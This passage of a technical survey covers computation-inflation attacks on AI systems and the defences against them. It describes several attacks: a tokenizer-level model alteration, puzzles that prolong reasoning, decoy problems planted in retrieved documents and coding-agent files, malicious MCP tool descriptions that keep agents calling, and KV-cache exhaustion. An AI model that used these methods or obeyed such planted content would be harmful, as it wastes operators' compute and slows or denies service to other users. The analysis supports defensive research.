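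3. It joins pieces again until the answer reaches the target length, in the order in which the tokenizer learned to join them. This keeps the most common fragments intact.

Across four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the answers used 1.99 to 2.46 times as many tokens as the same text normally needs. Average accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points on three of the models and rose on the fourth. On school mathematics, accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points on all four, and the increase in tokens was smaller. In a separate test on everyday requests, the altered model generated 2.56 times as many tokens and took 2.44 times as long, although its visible answers were 10% shorter.

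Like sponge poisoning, FragToken makes ordinary requests take more computation instead of exploiting rare requests that already take a lot. It passed five detectors about as easily as an unaltered model did, but those detectors look for strange prompts and repetitive text. The operator could probably detect it much more simply by running the finished answer through the tokenizer again and comparing the number of tokens with the number the model generated. The two were practically the same for the unaltered models.

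A token limit still bounds the time and energy each answer takes, but such a model fits less text within it. An answer that normally takes 1,000 tokens would need about 2,500, so a limit of 2,048 would cut it off.

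## How do reasoning, retrieved documents and tools raise the cost of a request?

One request can use far more computation than the length of its answer suggests. A model may write thousands of hidden tokens before it answers. An agent, a program that lets a model use tools to carry out a task, may run the model dozens of times. An attacker can lengthen these processes with a short question, text that the model retrieves, or a tool that it calls. The published factors of increase range from less than 2 to more than 14,000, largely because the studies measure them against very different baselines.

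### Why the amount of reasoning is hard to predict

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. It generates these reasoning tokens in the same loop as any other text and then adds the final answer, which may be a single line. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't show users the reasoning tokens, so two identical answers can differ greatly in cost without the user seeing why. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

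cost = κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens),

where κ is the average cost per token. The sender knows the input length and can often guess the length of the answer. The number of reasoning tokens depends on how much trial and error the problem causes, and neither the length of a question nor its difficulty for people is a good guide to that. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, gave several kinds of problem to three reasoning models:

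| Problem | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| Sudoku | 21,080 |
| Markov decision process (planning with uncertain outcomes) | 14,932 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench (trick questions about everyday situations) | 2,030 |

A Sudoku took more than twice as many tokens as an Olympiad problem. Kumar and colleagues suspect that problems with many small, checkable steps cause the longest reasoning, because the model tries again after each failed check. Badly posed questions can also cause long reasoning. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) reports earlier research which found that when a problem lacks a necessary premise, reasoning models tend to repeat the same reasoning instead of declining to answer.

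### Who pays for the extra tokens

The pricing of a service determines who loses money when reasoning gets longer, and therefore which attacks make sense:

| How the service charges | Who pays for extra tokens | What an attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| Free, or a flat monthly fee | The company that runs the model | Prompts, documents or tools |
| Free or fixed-price application that rents a model by the token | The application's owner | Prompts, documents or tools |
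| Direct access, charged by the token | The user | Documents or tools that the user's model reads or calls |

An attacker who wants to raise the bill of a user who pays by the token must insert content into that user's requests. The provider may even earn money from the extra tokens if it has spare capacity.

### Puzzles that cause long reasoning

ReasoningBomb targets flat-fee services. An attacker could simply look up hard puzzles, but Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a model to write new ones. The obvious training method would be to send every puzzle to a target model and reward long responses. But this gets slower as the puzzles get better, and on the researchers' server the time per puzzle rose from 23 to 191 seconds. They therefore predict the length instead of measuring it:

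1. They fine-tune a small reasoning model on 100 examples so that it writes puzzles within a limit, such as 128 or 256 tokens.
2. They train a small network to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the target's activations just after it has read a puzzle. This takes one forward pass, however long the full response would have been.
3. The puzzle-writing model generates eight puzzles at a time. Its reward rises with the predicted length and with how much a puzzle differs from the other seven. A puzzle over the limit earns nothing.
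4. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour, so that the puzzles still read like normal language.

Given two puzzles it had not seen in training, the predictor picked the one with the longer response about 71% of the time. This rough accuracy was enough because the training depends only on which of the eight puzzles are better than the others.

The researchers tested the puzzles on ten models: two ordinary language models, five open reasoning models, and the commercial models Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The table shows completion tokens, which include both the reasoning and the answer:

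| Prompts | All ten models | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 1,158 | 791 | 1,232 | 401 |
| SimpleBench | 4,267 | 6,407 | 1,505 | 4,253 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 11,926 | 18,136 | 2,222 | 9,591 |
| Puzzles from the untrained model | 12,201 | 13,057 | 4,785 | 19,328 |
| ReasoningBomb, 256-token limit | 18,759 | 21,538 | 6,783 | 24,701 |

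The average of 18,759 is 6 to 7 times the benign average for the two easier sets, 16 times the count for short factual questions alone, and only 1.6 times the count for competition problems. On Kimi-K2, an ordinary language model, the competition problems caused longer responses than the attack did. The training also added less than the factor of 6 to 7 implies, because puzzles from the untrained model already produced responses two thirds as long.

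The paper also reports a ratio of 286.7, which is roughly the number of completion tokens divided by the number of input tokens with the 128-token limit. The puzzles averaged 60 input tokens and caused 17,096 completion tokens. This ratio compares the attack's output with its own input, so it is not an amplification factor, which would compare the attack with ordinary requests. Competition problems have a ratio of 97 without any attack. With the 256-token limit, the models generated 10% more tokens, but the ratio fell to 104 because the puzzles averaged 181 input tokens.

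Kumar and colleagues give a price of $10 per million tokens for GPT-5's output. At that price, an average attack response costs about 7 cents, so an attacker who pays a flat $20 a month would use up the fee by sending ten puzzles a day. The provider's cost per token is probably lower than the list price, so it would lose money only after more puzzles than that.

*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lengthens a model's reasoning on an ordinary question by putting optimised text in front of it. The text is optimised mainly to make the model begin with a short phrase that suggests doubt, rather than to suppress the end-of-sequence token. After such a phrase, the model tends to keep re-examining its own work. The largest increase was 31.5 times with white-box access, on a set of school mathematics problems, and 18.5 times with black-box access. School problems normally need little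 reasoning, so they leave more room for a large increase than competition problems would.

### Documents that carry a second problem

Many applications search the web or a company's files and add what they find to the user's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can exploit this without sending any requests. In OverThink, the attacker adds a decoy to a page that the application is likely to retrieve. The decoy is a self-contained problem that takes many reasoning tokens to solve, with a pretext that gets the model to solve it while leaving almost no trace in the answer. To find strong decoys, the attacker has a language model write variations on the best ones so far, measures how much reasoning each causes, and repeats.

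The user asks an ordinary question and still gets a correct answer. These are the results for OpenAI's o1 with a decoy that fits any document:

| | Questions with long web articles (FreshQA) | Questions with short passages (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens, ordinary / attacked | 7,270 / 7,600 | 160 / 490 |
| Reasoning tokens, ordinary / attacked | 570 / 7,150 | 160 / 7,440 |
| Increase in reasoning | 13 times | 46 times |
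| Accuracy, ordinary / attacked | 91% / 95% | 100% / 100% |

The decoy caused almost the same amount of reasoning in both cases, and the factors differ because the short passages normally needed so little reasoning. The total price rises by a smaller factor than the reasoning, because the user or application also pays for the input. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the price rises 33-fold for the short passages and 3.7-fold for the long articles.

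Across nine models, the increase on SQuAD ranged from 13-fold to 46-fold. On stories that require several steps of deduction, ordinary reasoning was longer and the increase was at most 12-fold. Accuracy usually rose or fell by a few percentage points, though Claude 3.7's accuracy on murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. On FreshQA, o3-mini generated 2,180 reasoning tokens under attack and the later GPT-5 generated 3,610. Claude 3.7 generated 1,710 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, about 3,900. On SQuAD, however, GPT-5 generated fewer tokens than o3-mini, 2,940 against 4,900. A newer model may also reason longer on ordinary questions, so a higher token count under attack doesn't always mean that the attack increased the count by a larger factor.

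The attack also works on coding agents, which read files that strangers may have written. Kumar and colleagues put decoys into instruction files, code and README files (the introductory notes of a software project). The agent OpenCode, running Kimi K2.6, used up to 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens, and its code still passed all the tests. Claude Code's reasoning tokens increased less, by 1.1 to 2.8 times, but its other output grew by 2.1 to 4.2 times, so counting only reasoning tokens understates the effect. The researchers observed that the agents wrote extra files to solve the decoys.

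Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied the harder task of getting a malicious document retrieved. They trained a model to write documents that the search would retrieve and that would lengthen the response without changing the answer. Contradicting the other sources worked better than adding a decoy, because the model then reasoned about which source was right. The best method multiplied token use by an average of 13.1 on GPT-5, but by only 1.9 to 2.5 on the other three models. In the GPT-5 tests, the search retrieved the document for 85% of questions. For 64%, the document was retrieved and left the answer unchanged. For only 21%, the response also showed no sign of manipulation. The attacker wrote each document for a known question, so the results don't show how well one document would work against many questions.

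When the attack comes through a document, the person who sends the request isn't the attacker. Limits on each account's requests don't stop an attacker who has no account, and blocking the sender would punish an innocent user. The attacker also pays nothing for each expensive request. One popular page could affect everyone whose questions cause the system to retrieve it, although the attacker can't choose when that happens.

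### Why agents multiply the cost

An agent calls a model, carries out the action the model chose, adds the result to the conversation, and calls the model again. Each call usually includes everything so far. Suppose the initial prompt has *P* tokens and every tool result adds *T*. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, show that after *N* calls the model has received

*N* × *P* + *T* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2 input tokens.

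With a 2,000-token prompt and 1,000 tokens of results per call, ten calls use a total of 65,000 input tokens and fifty calls use 1,325,000. Five times as many calls therefore use about 20 times as much input. Providers usually charge less for cached input, which reduces the added cost but does not eliminate it.

Ordinary agents already use a lot of tokens for this reason. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 programming tasks. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code, and most were input tokens. Users generally pay for these tokens even if the agent fails, and most models used more tokens on tasks they couldn't solve.

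Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the results of a tool that the victim already uses. The attacker pads these results, which stay in the conversation, so the victim pays for them again at every later call. The paper's largest factor, 14,293, is the ratio of a session's total input to the input of its first call. This ratio is a poor measure of the attack because it is high for any long session, including the harmless fifty-call example above, where it would be 662. It is fairer to compare prices. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, 136 times as much as the most expensive benign one, which cost $0.025.

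### Tools that ask for one more call

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, attack the number of calls and their length at the same time. Their attacker runs a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The server keeps the tool's name and function but changes the descriptions of its arguments and the messages it returns:

1. The user asks for something, and the agent calls the tool as usual.
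2. The altered description tells the model that the task has several stages and that each call must include a long list. The list has no use except to take up tokens.
3. The server replies that the stage is complete and requests the next one. If the model shortens the list, the server asks for a correction.
4. After the last stage, the server returns the real result and the agent answers the user correctly.

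The researchers used an automated search to find wordings that models follow reliably. Limiting the length of each response doesn't stop the attack, because every call can reach the limit. In these tests, each response could have up to 16,384 tokens and the researchers budgeted for six tool calls, so the total could reach 98,304 tokens.

They tested six models on two sets of simple tasks, each of which normally needs a single tool:

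| Model | Task set | Ordinary output tokens | Under attack | Factor | Tasks solved, ordinary | Attack worked and task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 84% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 32B | ToolBench | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 95% | 81% |
| Seed 32B | ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 90% | 84% |

The abstract describes 658 as the increase in cost per query, but it is the increase in output tokens. Mistral Large has the largest factor because its ordinary responses were so short. Under attack, it generated fewer tokens than the other models in the table. The researchers also measured energy on their own GPUs, where it rose by factors of the same order, 535 for Mistral Large on the same tasks and 561 for Llama on ToolBench.

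These factors apply to tasks that normally take a few hundred tokens. If the attack added 80,000 tokens to a programming task that already uses a million, the total would grow by only 8%. Zhou and colleagues ran all their experiments in a simulator instead of on a commercial agent, and they assumed that the victim had already connected the malicious server.

### Tests on newer models

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, November 2026) has the newest agent results. It tested Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Nemotron 3 Super as agents inside business software sold by flat subscription. The attacker is a customer who can add a tool, and the software company pays for the model.

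The tool in this attack accurately reports whether some background work, such as synchronising a staff directory, has finished. The customer's prompt gives the agent a normal task and asks it to confirm that this work is complete before stopping. If other users keep changing the directory, the work never finishes and the agent keeps checking. In one test, Qwen made 4 tool calls with the original prompt, 5 with the new prompt when the directory wasn't changing, and 40, the most the test allowed, when updates continued.

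The table shows the increase in tool calls on five sets of business tasks, as a geometric mean (an average suited to ratios), and the largest increase in calls or requests on any set:

| Model | Mean increase on business tasks | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.3 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.8 | 60 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 8.1 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.1 | 93.9 |

Sonnet 5 resisted the attack best on the business tasks but had the largest increase of all on a simulated collection of apps, from 29 requests to about 2,700. The numbers of calls and requests are only proxies for the work done. In a separate comparison, the attack increased total tokens by a median factor of 8.7. Yu and colleagues chose the tasks and simulated the background updates, so these figures show what can happen on current models, not what a typical customer could achieve. None of these studies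 tested the leading models of late 2026.

### Hard requests and hostile ones

These attacks are hard to recognise because a hostile request can look just like a legitimate hard one. A mathematician could even send the same puzzle as an attacker. Liu, Wang and colleagues checked their puzzles with filters that examine both the prompt and the response. The filters flagged 1.6% of the puzzles and 1.1% of the competition problems.

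The number of tokens a request uses doesn't show whether it is an attack either, because ordinary requests vary so much. Bai and colleagues ran each programming task four times with each model. The largest run typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a smaller spread of 1.34 times between identical runs, but replacing a full specification with a plain description raised token use by 30%. Difficulty ratings by human experts are a weak guide to token use. Nearly 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task of over an hour. The models also predicted their own token use poorly and consistently underestimated it.

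Suppose one request in 1,000 is hostile, and every hostile request uses more than 10,000 tokens, as do 1% of legitimate requests. Out of 100,000 requests, an alarm set at 10,000 tokens would flag all 100 hostile ones and 999 legitimate ones, so about ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

Some of the attacks leave clearer signs than a high token count. In OverThink, the model solves a problem unrelated to the user's question, which someone reading the reasoning could notice. A tool that needs 57,000 tokens for a task that used to take 87 stands out when compared with its earlier use. Zhou and colleagues found that safety filters flagged fewer than 3% of their attacks, which contained none of the harmful content those filters look for. OverServe is harder to classify because the tool's output is accurate, the customer did ask for confirmation, and a legitimate customer might make the same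 request without knowing that the directory never stops changing.

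## When does an expensive input make a service unavailable?

An expensive input makes a service unavailable when it uses up the time before a deadline or the capacity that other users need. The amplification factor alone doesn't determine whether this happens. One attack described below multiplies the counted operations by 870 but only doubles the response time. Another adds about 60% to a server's work and makes other users' p99 latency ten times as long. In their survey, Gu and colleagues list six properties of a system that decide the outcome:

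1. the share of the normal running time that the slowed stage takes
2. how far the inflated count can rise before it reaches a ceiling, compared with the time to spare
3. the caps and timeouts already in place
4. whether extra work accumulates from one input to the next
5. whether other users share the same hardware
6. what the system does when a result is late

### How one slow stage affects the whole

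Suppose a system runs its stages one after another and normally takes time *T*. One stage takes a share *f* of that time, and an attack makes it *A* times slower. The other stages still take (1 − *f*) × *T*, so the total is

(1 − *f*) × *T* + *A* × *f* × *T* = *T* × (1 + *f*(*A* − 1)).

The whole system therefore slows by a factor of 1 + *f*(*A* − 1). If one stage becomes 20 times slower, the system takes 1.95 times as long when that stage normally accounts for 5% of the running time, and 10.5 times as long when it accounts for half.

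With a deadline *D*, the result is late if *T* × (1 + *f*(*A* − 1)) is greater than *D*, which means

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1) / *f*.

We can check this against Groundswell, the attack that floods a detector with phantom objects. NMS normally took 1.7 of the detector's 15.2 milliseconds, or 11%, and the deadline was 30 milliseconds. The formula predicts that a frame will be late if NMS becomes more than 9.7 times slower. The detector missed the deadline under the most aggressive version of the attack, which made NMS 18 times slower, but met it under the mildest, which made NMS 6.8 times slower. For the aggressive version, the formula predicts a total of 44.2 milliseconds, slightly more than the measured 41.4.

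SlowTrack's average slowdowns, 453.8 for tracking and 28.4 for the whole camera pipeline, imply a share of

*f* = (28.4 − 1) / (453.8 − 1) ≈ 0.06,

so tracking normally takes about 6% of the time. This is only approximate, because both factors are averages over four systems with different shares. Suppose tracking takes 2% of the time in one system and slows 800-fold, and takes 20% in another and slows 100-fold. The average factors are 450 for tracking and 18.9 for the whole, which imply a share of 4%, although the two shares average 11%. The formula also assumes that stages don't overlap and that the attack slows only one of them.

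### Ceilings, caps and late results

If the deadline in the Groundswell example were 100 milliseconds, NMS would have to become about 51 times slower for the detector to miss it. But YOLOv5 produces only about 25,000 candidate boxes. If NMS time grows with the square of the number of candidates, passing all of them to NMS would make it about 31 times slower than normal, so no attack on NMS alone could make the detector miss the deadline. For generated text, the operator's maximum output length usually limits the slowdown.

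A system that reaches its cap may respond on time but cut off the answer, skip frames or refuse requests. An operator who looks only at latency would miss these failures, so Gu and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of results that the system truncates, drops or refuses.

An input can keep causing extra work after it has been processed if it leaves something behind in the system, such as SlowTrack's false tracks or a queue of unfinished requests. The size of the backlog and the time needed to clear it then matter more than the amplification factor of any single input.

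The harm from a late result also depends on what the system does when a result is late. SlowTrack caused crashes in most of its simulated drives. A car that stops safely whenever perception falls behind might avoid crashing, but an attacker could then keep it from driving at all. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that whether SlowTrack would work in the physical world remains unclear.

### Pipelines of several models

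When a system contains several models, an attacker may be able to choose which one to overload. A traffic camera system might use a detector to find cars and people, then run a licence-plate model on every car and a face recognition model on every person. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on systems of this kind. The attack slightly alters an image so that the detector reports many phantom objects of the type handled by the model that needs the most computation. In one of the systems attacked, processing a car took about 332 billion operations and processing a person about 10 billion.

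Across five pipelines, the attack multiplied the number of operations by 329 to 2,407. Three earlier attacks aimed only at the detector multiplied it by at most 117. The pipelines used models with untrained weights, so the factors may differ in a working system. When the researchers had access only to a similar detector, not the target, the factors fell to between 3.6 and 58.

The path with the most operations is not always the slowest. In the traffic pipeline, phantom cars multiplied operations by 983 and latency by 87, while phantom people multiplied operations by 336 and latency by 305. Phantom people caused more delay because the GPU ran the many small face recognition jobs largely one after another.

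In a smart-home pipeline, the attack raised the number of operations 870-fold but only doubled latency, from 5.7 to 11.7 seconds. A language model at the end of the pipeline accounted for most of the normal latency, and the attack barely affected this model because it received only a short summary of the earlier results. Li and colleagues conclude that computation could rise by two to three orders of magnitude while users notice only a few seconds' delay. But their count of operations apparently leaves out the language model. They report 3.25 billion operations for an ordinary image, and even a language model with only a billion parameters needs about 2 billion per token. If the count included the language model, the increase would be far smaller than 870-fold.

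The researchers also built a traffic pipeline from fully trained models and tested it on ten images:

| Images and settings | Images per second | Licence-plate jobs | Jobs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attack, stricter detector and batches of 16 | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, the same with buffers limited to 100 jobs | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 |

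Without a defence, ten images took 30 minutes instead of 17 seconds. One attacked image among a hundred halved the throughput. Limiting the buffers between models restored 50 to 69% of the normal speed, depending on the other settings, but the system dropped 96.1 to 96.7% of the jobs. With the same limits, it dropped no jobs on ordinary images.

Li and colleagues warn that such a system would fail to record 96% of passing vehicles during an attack. That would be true only if the system dropped real vehicles at the same rate as phantoms, which they did not measure. But the buffers don't distinguish between the two, so the system would probably drop some real vehicles.

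### Queues near full capacity

When users share a server, a small increase in work can cause a large increase in waiting. Consider a server that handles one request at a time, and call the share of time it is busy its load. If requests arrive at random, and the time each one needs follows an exponential distribution (most are short and a few are long), then

mean response time = mean processing time / (1 − load).

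At 45% load, the average response takes 1.8 times as long as the processing itself. This rises to 10 times at 90% load and 33 times at 97%. Going from 45% to 97% roughly doubles the work but makes responses about 18 times slower. At 97% load, only 3% of the server's capacity is left for clearing a backlog.

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) used this effect against a system that splits work between a device and the cloud. A small model on the device takes 1.3 milliseconds to classify an image. If the probabilities of its two most likely labels are too close, the device sends the image to a larger cloud model, which takes 27.4 milliseconds. The attack brings the two probabilities closer by changing each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels. This raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, or 2.16 times as many. If every request were attacked, a server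 at 45% load would reach 97.2%, and by the formula its mean response time would rise twentyfold.

The researchers then simulated a cloud server that can process 36.5 images per second. Fifty clients each send one image per second to their own device, and normally the devices pass on about 23 of these, a load of 63%. When half the clients attack, the devices pass on about 36.5, which is all the server can handle, although the clients send no more images than before. The table shows the p99 latency of the other clients' cloud requests:

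| How requests arrive | Without attack | Under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 166 ms | 1,737 ms | 10.5 |
| At regular intervals, all clients at once | 757 ms | 1,712 ms | 2.26 |
| At regular intervals, clients at different times | 133 ms | 1,702 ms | 12.8 |
| In bursts of four | 302 ms | 1,643 ms | 5.4 |

The latency under attack is nearly the same in every row because the server holds at most 64 requests and rejects any beyond that, and 64 × 27.4 milliseconds is about 1.75 seconds. The factors differ mainly because the normal latency differs. When 40% of the clients attacked instead of 50%, the load was 93% and the p99 latency ranged from 266 to 1,062 milliseconds.

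These results depend on the server already being fairly busy. The simulation used processing times measured on an A100 but left out network delays, and the simulated server processed one image at a time. A server that groups images into batches could probably handle more, so the attacker would need more clients to overload it.

### Why long answers don't always delay other users

Language model servers process many requests together. With static batching, the server starts a group of requests and waits for the longest answer before it starts the next group. Suppose each token takes 30 milliseconds, 15 requests need 100 tokens each, and an attacker's request needs 2,000. The 15 ordinary answers are complete after 3 seconds, but the next group can't start until the attacker's request finishes at 60 seconds.

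With continuous batching, the server updates the group after every token. A request leaves as soon as its answer is complete, and a waiting request takes its place. In the example, 15 new requests can start after 3 seconds, and the attacker's request occupies only one of the 16 places.

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this protects other users when Qwen3-8B runs on a single GPU with vLLM, a widely used open-source server program. Between half and three quarters of the requests were LoopLLM prompts, which make a model repeat itself. Other users' time to first token, which includes waiting in the queue, rose by only 3 to 5.7%. Each later token took about 7% longer, because the GPU must read the KV cache of every running request at each step.

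This protection fails when the KV cache is full. Under vLLM's default settings, two things then happen:

- The server admits requests strictly in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue doesn't fit into memory, all the others wait behind it, even those that would fit.
- If the running requests outgrow the memory, the server evicts the one it admitted most recently. It may discard that request's KV cache and later process the prompt and the partial answer again. A few more tokens from an attacker can therefore force the server to reprocess thousands.

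The researchers' own attack, Fill and Squeeze, exploits both. It fills the memory with long answers, then keeps it full with shorter, cheaper ones. The attacker can't see how full the memory is, but can estimate it from the time between tokens in the answers they receive. The table shows other users' average time to first token in seconds. ExtendAttack, an earlier method, lengthens a model's reasoning.

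| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

Long answers do little harm while a server has memory to spare, but they can cause long delays once it runs out. Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that attacks that only lengthen the output are largely ineffective against modern servers, but their table suggests the narrower conclusion. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone delayed other users more than Fill and Squeeze with plain prompts did. LoopLLM and ExtendAttack also caused evictions on all three models, so they had filled the memory, although neither was designed to.

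More hardware helps the defender because it provides more memory. Spreading the model over four GPUs instead of two greatly reduced the delays, and with eight the attack no longer worked. Ordinary traffic helps the attacker because other users fill part of the memory at busy times, which made the attack about 40% cheaper.

*ThinkTrap* (2025) reports a much larger effect from long output alone. Its attack cut a service's throughput to as little as 1% of capacity with no more than ten requests per minute. This can happen even with continuous batching if the answers are long enough. If ten requests arrived each minute and each ran for six minutes, 60 would be running at once, more than a server with 16 places could hold. But a large provider spreads its traffic over many servers, so a single account would probably not have this effect on the whole service.

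### What an attack costs

Gu and colleagues recommend separating the one-time cost of developing an attack from the cost of each use, and counting failed attempts. They also note that cost may not deter someone who wants to cause a crash.

An attacker may need little effort to find expensive inputs, or may not need to search for them at all. On GateDrain's system, an attacker who could observe only whether an image went to the cloud needed at most 31 queries per image to raise the share sent there to 88.5%. Because 46% of ordinary images already go to the cloud, an attacker who can choose the images doesn't have to alter them. For language models, Wang and colleagues found that plain instructions to write at length produced answers about as long as those from optimised prompts, and cost 100 to 500 times less to prepare.

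The attacker may also have to pay for the tokens. At Wang and colleagues' example prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, a 100-token prompt with an 8,000-token answer costs about 1.2 cents. Their complete Fill and Squeeze runs cost between $0.42 and $0.95 each. The provider collects this money, but other customers still have to wait. The server also produces no new tokens to bill when it reprocesses an evicted request.

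In *What is a denial of wallet attack?*, Hatagale uses "denial of wallet" for attacks that run up the bill of a company whose application uses a model billed by the token. At $1.50 per million output tokens, 100,000 answers of 8,000 tokens each would cost the company $1,200, compared with $45 if each answer had 300 tokens. One account sending ten requests per minute would need about a week to request them all.

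### Attacks outside research

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker using inputs that require unusually heavy computation to make an AI service slow or unavailable. Researchers have shown in experiments that such inputs work on commercial services, as in the test on Microsoft's translator. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, since an operator could easily mistake one for a busy period or a few demanding users.

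Criminals target AI services for their computing power. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that searched the internet for poorly protected AI systems and sold access to them. Decoy systems run by Cohen and Fogel's company recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. These attackers wanted to resell the computation, which is probably more profitable than wasting it to make a service unavailable.

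## Which defences limit the cost of an input, and at what price?

A system can guarantee a maximum on the energy and time an input takes only by refusing to do more than a set amount of work. This limit also works against new attacks, but it cuts off some ordinary requests, and during an attack it may cut off many. Other defences, which try to detect hostile inputs, clean them, or train the model to resist them, can reduce the effect of known attacks but don't guarantee a maximum.

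### Choosing a cut-off

Shumailov and colleagues propose measuring, before deployment, how much time or energy ordinary inputs need, and then setting a cut-off at which the system stops and returns an error. They expect this to be enough when the attacker wants to drain a battery. In a self-driving car, an error could be as dangerous as a delay, so they recommend designing the system for the worst case and giving it a fallback. They mention draft safety standards under which a confused car slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver.

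The price of a cut-off depends on how much ordinary inputs vary. In their simulator, the energy of ordinary 50-character inputs had a standard deviation of 31% of the mean on one language task and less than 1% on another. Suppose energy use follows a normal distribution and a service receives 100,000 ordinary requests a day:

| Cut-off | Ordinary requests rejected per day | Most an attacker can use, variable task | Most an attacker can use, steady task |
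|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 15,866 | 1.31 × mean | 1.01 × mean |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 2,275 | 1.62 × mean | 1.02 × mean |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 135 | 1.94 × mean | 1.03 × mean |

Requests to chat services vary far more. In Garland and Heneghan's model of a mixed workload, a cut-off that rejects 1% of ordinary requests still lets an attacker use 29 times the median energy. Lowering this to about 9 times would mean rejecting the 5% of ordinary requests that need the most work, such as long reasoning problems. The system also has to use energy up to the cut-off before it can stop a request.

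For image classifiers, a cut-off is a poor way to separate sponge images from ordinary photographs. The densest ordinary photographs that Müller and Quiring found for ResNet-18 produced slightly more non-zero activations than the images from either sponge search, so any cut-off that stops those sponge images would also stop these photographs.

### Where the limit acts

The survey by Gu and colleagues separates four kinds of control according to what they restrict:

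| Control | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Admission cap | Items entering a stage, and so the stage's own work | Pass only the 1,000 most confident boxes to NMS |
| Emission cap | Items leaving a stage, and so the next stage's work | Report at most 300 boxes |
| Time limit | Elapsed time | Abandon the remaining images in a batch |
| Constant-time execution | Differences in time between inputs | Always do the maximum number of comparisons |

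Limiting the number of tokens a language model can output also limits the computation it spends generating them, because each output token takes a forward pass. The limit doesn't reduce the computation needed to process the prompt.

A limit on final detections doesn't reduce the number of comparisons NMS makes, because common software applies the limit only after comparing all the candidates. If 19,000 candidates don't overlap, NMS makes about 180 million comparisons. Stopping as soon as it had kept 300 boxes would require at most 300 × 19,000 = 5.7 million. Limiting NMS to 1,000 candidates would reduce the number to about 500,000. The survey found no measurements of how much limiting the candidates shortens NMS during an attack.

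A time limit works whatever caused the delay, but it leaves results missing or incomplete. It also needs adjusting for each device. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) avoids using time to detect attacks because of this adjustment, and because an overheated chip or another program could set off a false alarm.

Constant-time execution removes differences in running time by making every input take as long as the slowest. If a detector takes 15 milliseconds on an ordinary image and 41 under attack, a constant-time version would need at least 41 milliseconds for every image. Researchers have proposed constant-time non-maximum suppression (NMS) mainly to stop running times from leaking information.

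### Limits inside a tracker

SlowTrack fills a tracker with false tracks over many frames, so a limit on the detections in each frame doesn't stop it. TrackShield works inside the tracker ByteTrack and has three parts:

1. Before each of ByteTrack's three matching steps, an admission cap lets in a fixed number of tracks and detections. This cap is always on.
2. When a frame looks unusual, the tracker accepts at most 15 new tracks.
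3. When at least three of the last five frames look unusual, the tracker deletes every track that meets two of three conditions: it is young, it has few matches, or its confidence is low.

A frame looks unusual if counts such as the number of tracks or unmatched detections are far from their recent normal level.

Gu and colleagues set the caps at about the 99th percentile of the counts in ordinary video. In their timing test, the tracker could compare at most

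24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 pairs per frame.

Without the caps, 1,678 tracks and 500 detections would make 839,000 pairs. They ran the test on a Jetson AGX Orin:

| Condition | Average number of tracks | Tracking time | p99 of whole pipeline | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.3 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,678 | 139.9 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
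| Attack, parts 2 and 3 only | 365 | 44.2 ms | 94.6 ms | 100% |
| Attack, admission cap only | 490 | 12.6 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, all three parts | 1.8 | 6.3 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

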